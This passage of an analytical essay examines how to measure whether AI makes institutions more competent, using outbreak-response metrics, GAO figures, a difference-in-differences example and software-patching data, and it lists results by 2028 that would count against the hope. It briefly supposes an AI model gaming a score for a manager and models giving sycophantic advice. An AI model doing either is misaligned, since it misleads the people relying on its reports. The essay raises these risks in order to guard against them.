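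Hard cases can also be left out of the data without any dishonesty. Liberia had 138 outbreaks and other health events between January 2024 and June 2025, and officials assessed 134 of them against the 7-1-7 target. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* explains that they excluded the other four mainly because of severe laboratory delays, so the results omit some of the slowest cases. In Thailand, only 58% of outbreaks had records complete enough to judge all three parts of the target. Countries also choose whether to contribute to the global figures in the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Global Data Dashboard*, and those proud of their results may be more willing to.

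Another way to make a delay look shorter is to start measuring it late. FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had cut its "final review time" to less than 30 days. That is useful progress, but final review is only the last stage of approval, which is itself only part of the adoption lag.

Changing the definition can have a similar effect. The share of GAO's recommendations that agencies carried out fell to 70% in fiscal year 2024 and then rose to 77%. However, GAO had started to allow five years instead of four, because it thought increasingly complex problems took agencies longer to fix. It disclosed the change and still missed its 80% target, so this doesn't look like gaming. But anyone who compared only the two percentages might wrongly conclude that agencies had become more responsive.

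AI could make these indicators easier to game. If a manager asks an intent-aligned assistant to raise a score by March, the assistant may find the quickest way, which may not make anyone safer. Publishing the dates for every case, including unfinished ones, would let outsiders recalculate the score. It also helps to pair measures that are hard to game at the same time, such as the median repair time and the share of flaws repaired.

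### An attribution example

Even if a score improves honestly, AI may not be the reason. Suppose some agencies get early access to a frontier model and their median repair time falls from 60 days to 40. Over the same period, the median at other agencies falls from 60 days to 55. Those other agencies give an idea of what would have happened without the model, so

**estimated effect = (60 − 40) − (60 − 55) = 15 days**

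This calculation removes the effect of anything that helped both groups equally, such as a new law on software repairs. But it assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without early access. This may be false, because AI companies may prefer to give early access to capable agencies, which may have been improving faster anyway. If the group with early access would have cut its repair time by 12 days without it, early access saved only 8 days.

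The estimate could also be too low. Agencies with early access might find flaws in widely used software, and the resulting patches would help everyone. If that explains the whole 5-day improvement at the other agencies, the model saved the first group 20 days.

Choosing by lottery which applicant agencies get early access would solve most of the first problem. Comparing groups of agencies that share little software would reduce the second. But with only a few agencies in each group, a 15-day difference could still be luck. The agencies with early access may also have received free credits and help from the developer's engineers, so a fairer test would give the other agencies equally valuable support without the model.

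The average also doesn't show which agencies benefit. If the well-run half save 25 days and the other half save only 5, the average is still 15. That pattern would support the circularity objection, although even the weaker agencies would have gained something. And a lottery among applicants can't measure the effect on agencies so badly run that they never apply.

Even if further tests confirmed that early access saved 15 days, agencies might have achieved this by taking staff from other work, or attackers might have become 30 days faster in the meantime. The result also wouldn't show that governments had become better at judging a rival's intentions or agreeing on a treaty.

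### Competence against difficulty

Competence has to rise faster than the difficulty of the problems. Software repair figures for 2025 suggest how organisations can work as hard as before and still fall behind. The median organisation had 50% more of the listed flaws to patch than in 2024. An organisation that patched 38% of 100 flaws in 2024 and 26% of 150 in 2025 would have increased its repairs from 38 to 39, while the number left unpatched rose from 62 to 111.

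This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but other data also suggest the problem grew quickly. The security company Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that such flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way for hackers to break in.

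Forecasters' errors can grow because storms are harder to predict, even if the forecasters aren't getting worse. In 2025, hurricane forecasters' errors in predicting the strength of Atlantic storms were larger than the average for the previous five years, particularly because many storms strengthened very quickly. But their skill, a measure that adjusts for how hard the season was, remained close to its record.

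Other institutions could build a similar baseline by testing last year's methods on this year's problems. For example, a security team could try to repair a random sample of new flaws with the tools it had a year earlier. If the old tools did much worse on the new flaws than they had on the old ones, the team would know the flaws had become harder and could account for that. This would be expensive for software and nearly impossible for diplomacy, because diplomats can't negotiate the same treaty once with old methods and again with new ones.

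### Results that would count against the hope

After any disappointing year, a supporter of deferral can say that the next model will do better. This may even be true, but it makes the hope impossible to test unless people choose the tests and a deadline in advance. The end of 2028 would be a reasonable deadline, since it allows three years of progress from the 2025 figures. By then, these results would count against the hope:

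- In a lottery, agencies with early access repair serious flaws no faster than the others, or only the agencies that were already fast improve.
- Organisations still fully patch less than 38% of the listed flaws, the level of 2024, although most of them use AI for security.
- Official hurricane forecasts fall further behind the best AI model every year.
- Agencies get new models within weeks but carry out no more than 77% of GAO's recommendations within five years.
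- No two rival states have agreed to inspections of AI training, although both use AI to prepare their negotiations.

The lottery result would be the most convincing because it would be hard to explain away. The missing inspections would be weaker evidence, since governments might have good reasons not to sign, and a single treaty could quickly change the situation. The second result would also be ambiguous if attackers had become much stronger. AI might have prevented an even worse decline, but defenders would still be losing ground, leaving targets such as hospitals less safe.

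A supporter could also object that the models were not intent-aligned. That might explain failures caused by sycophantic advice, but not cases in which officials left sound advice unread. To tell these cases apart later, institutions would need to start recording now what they asked, what the model answered and what they did next.
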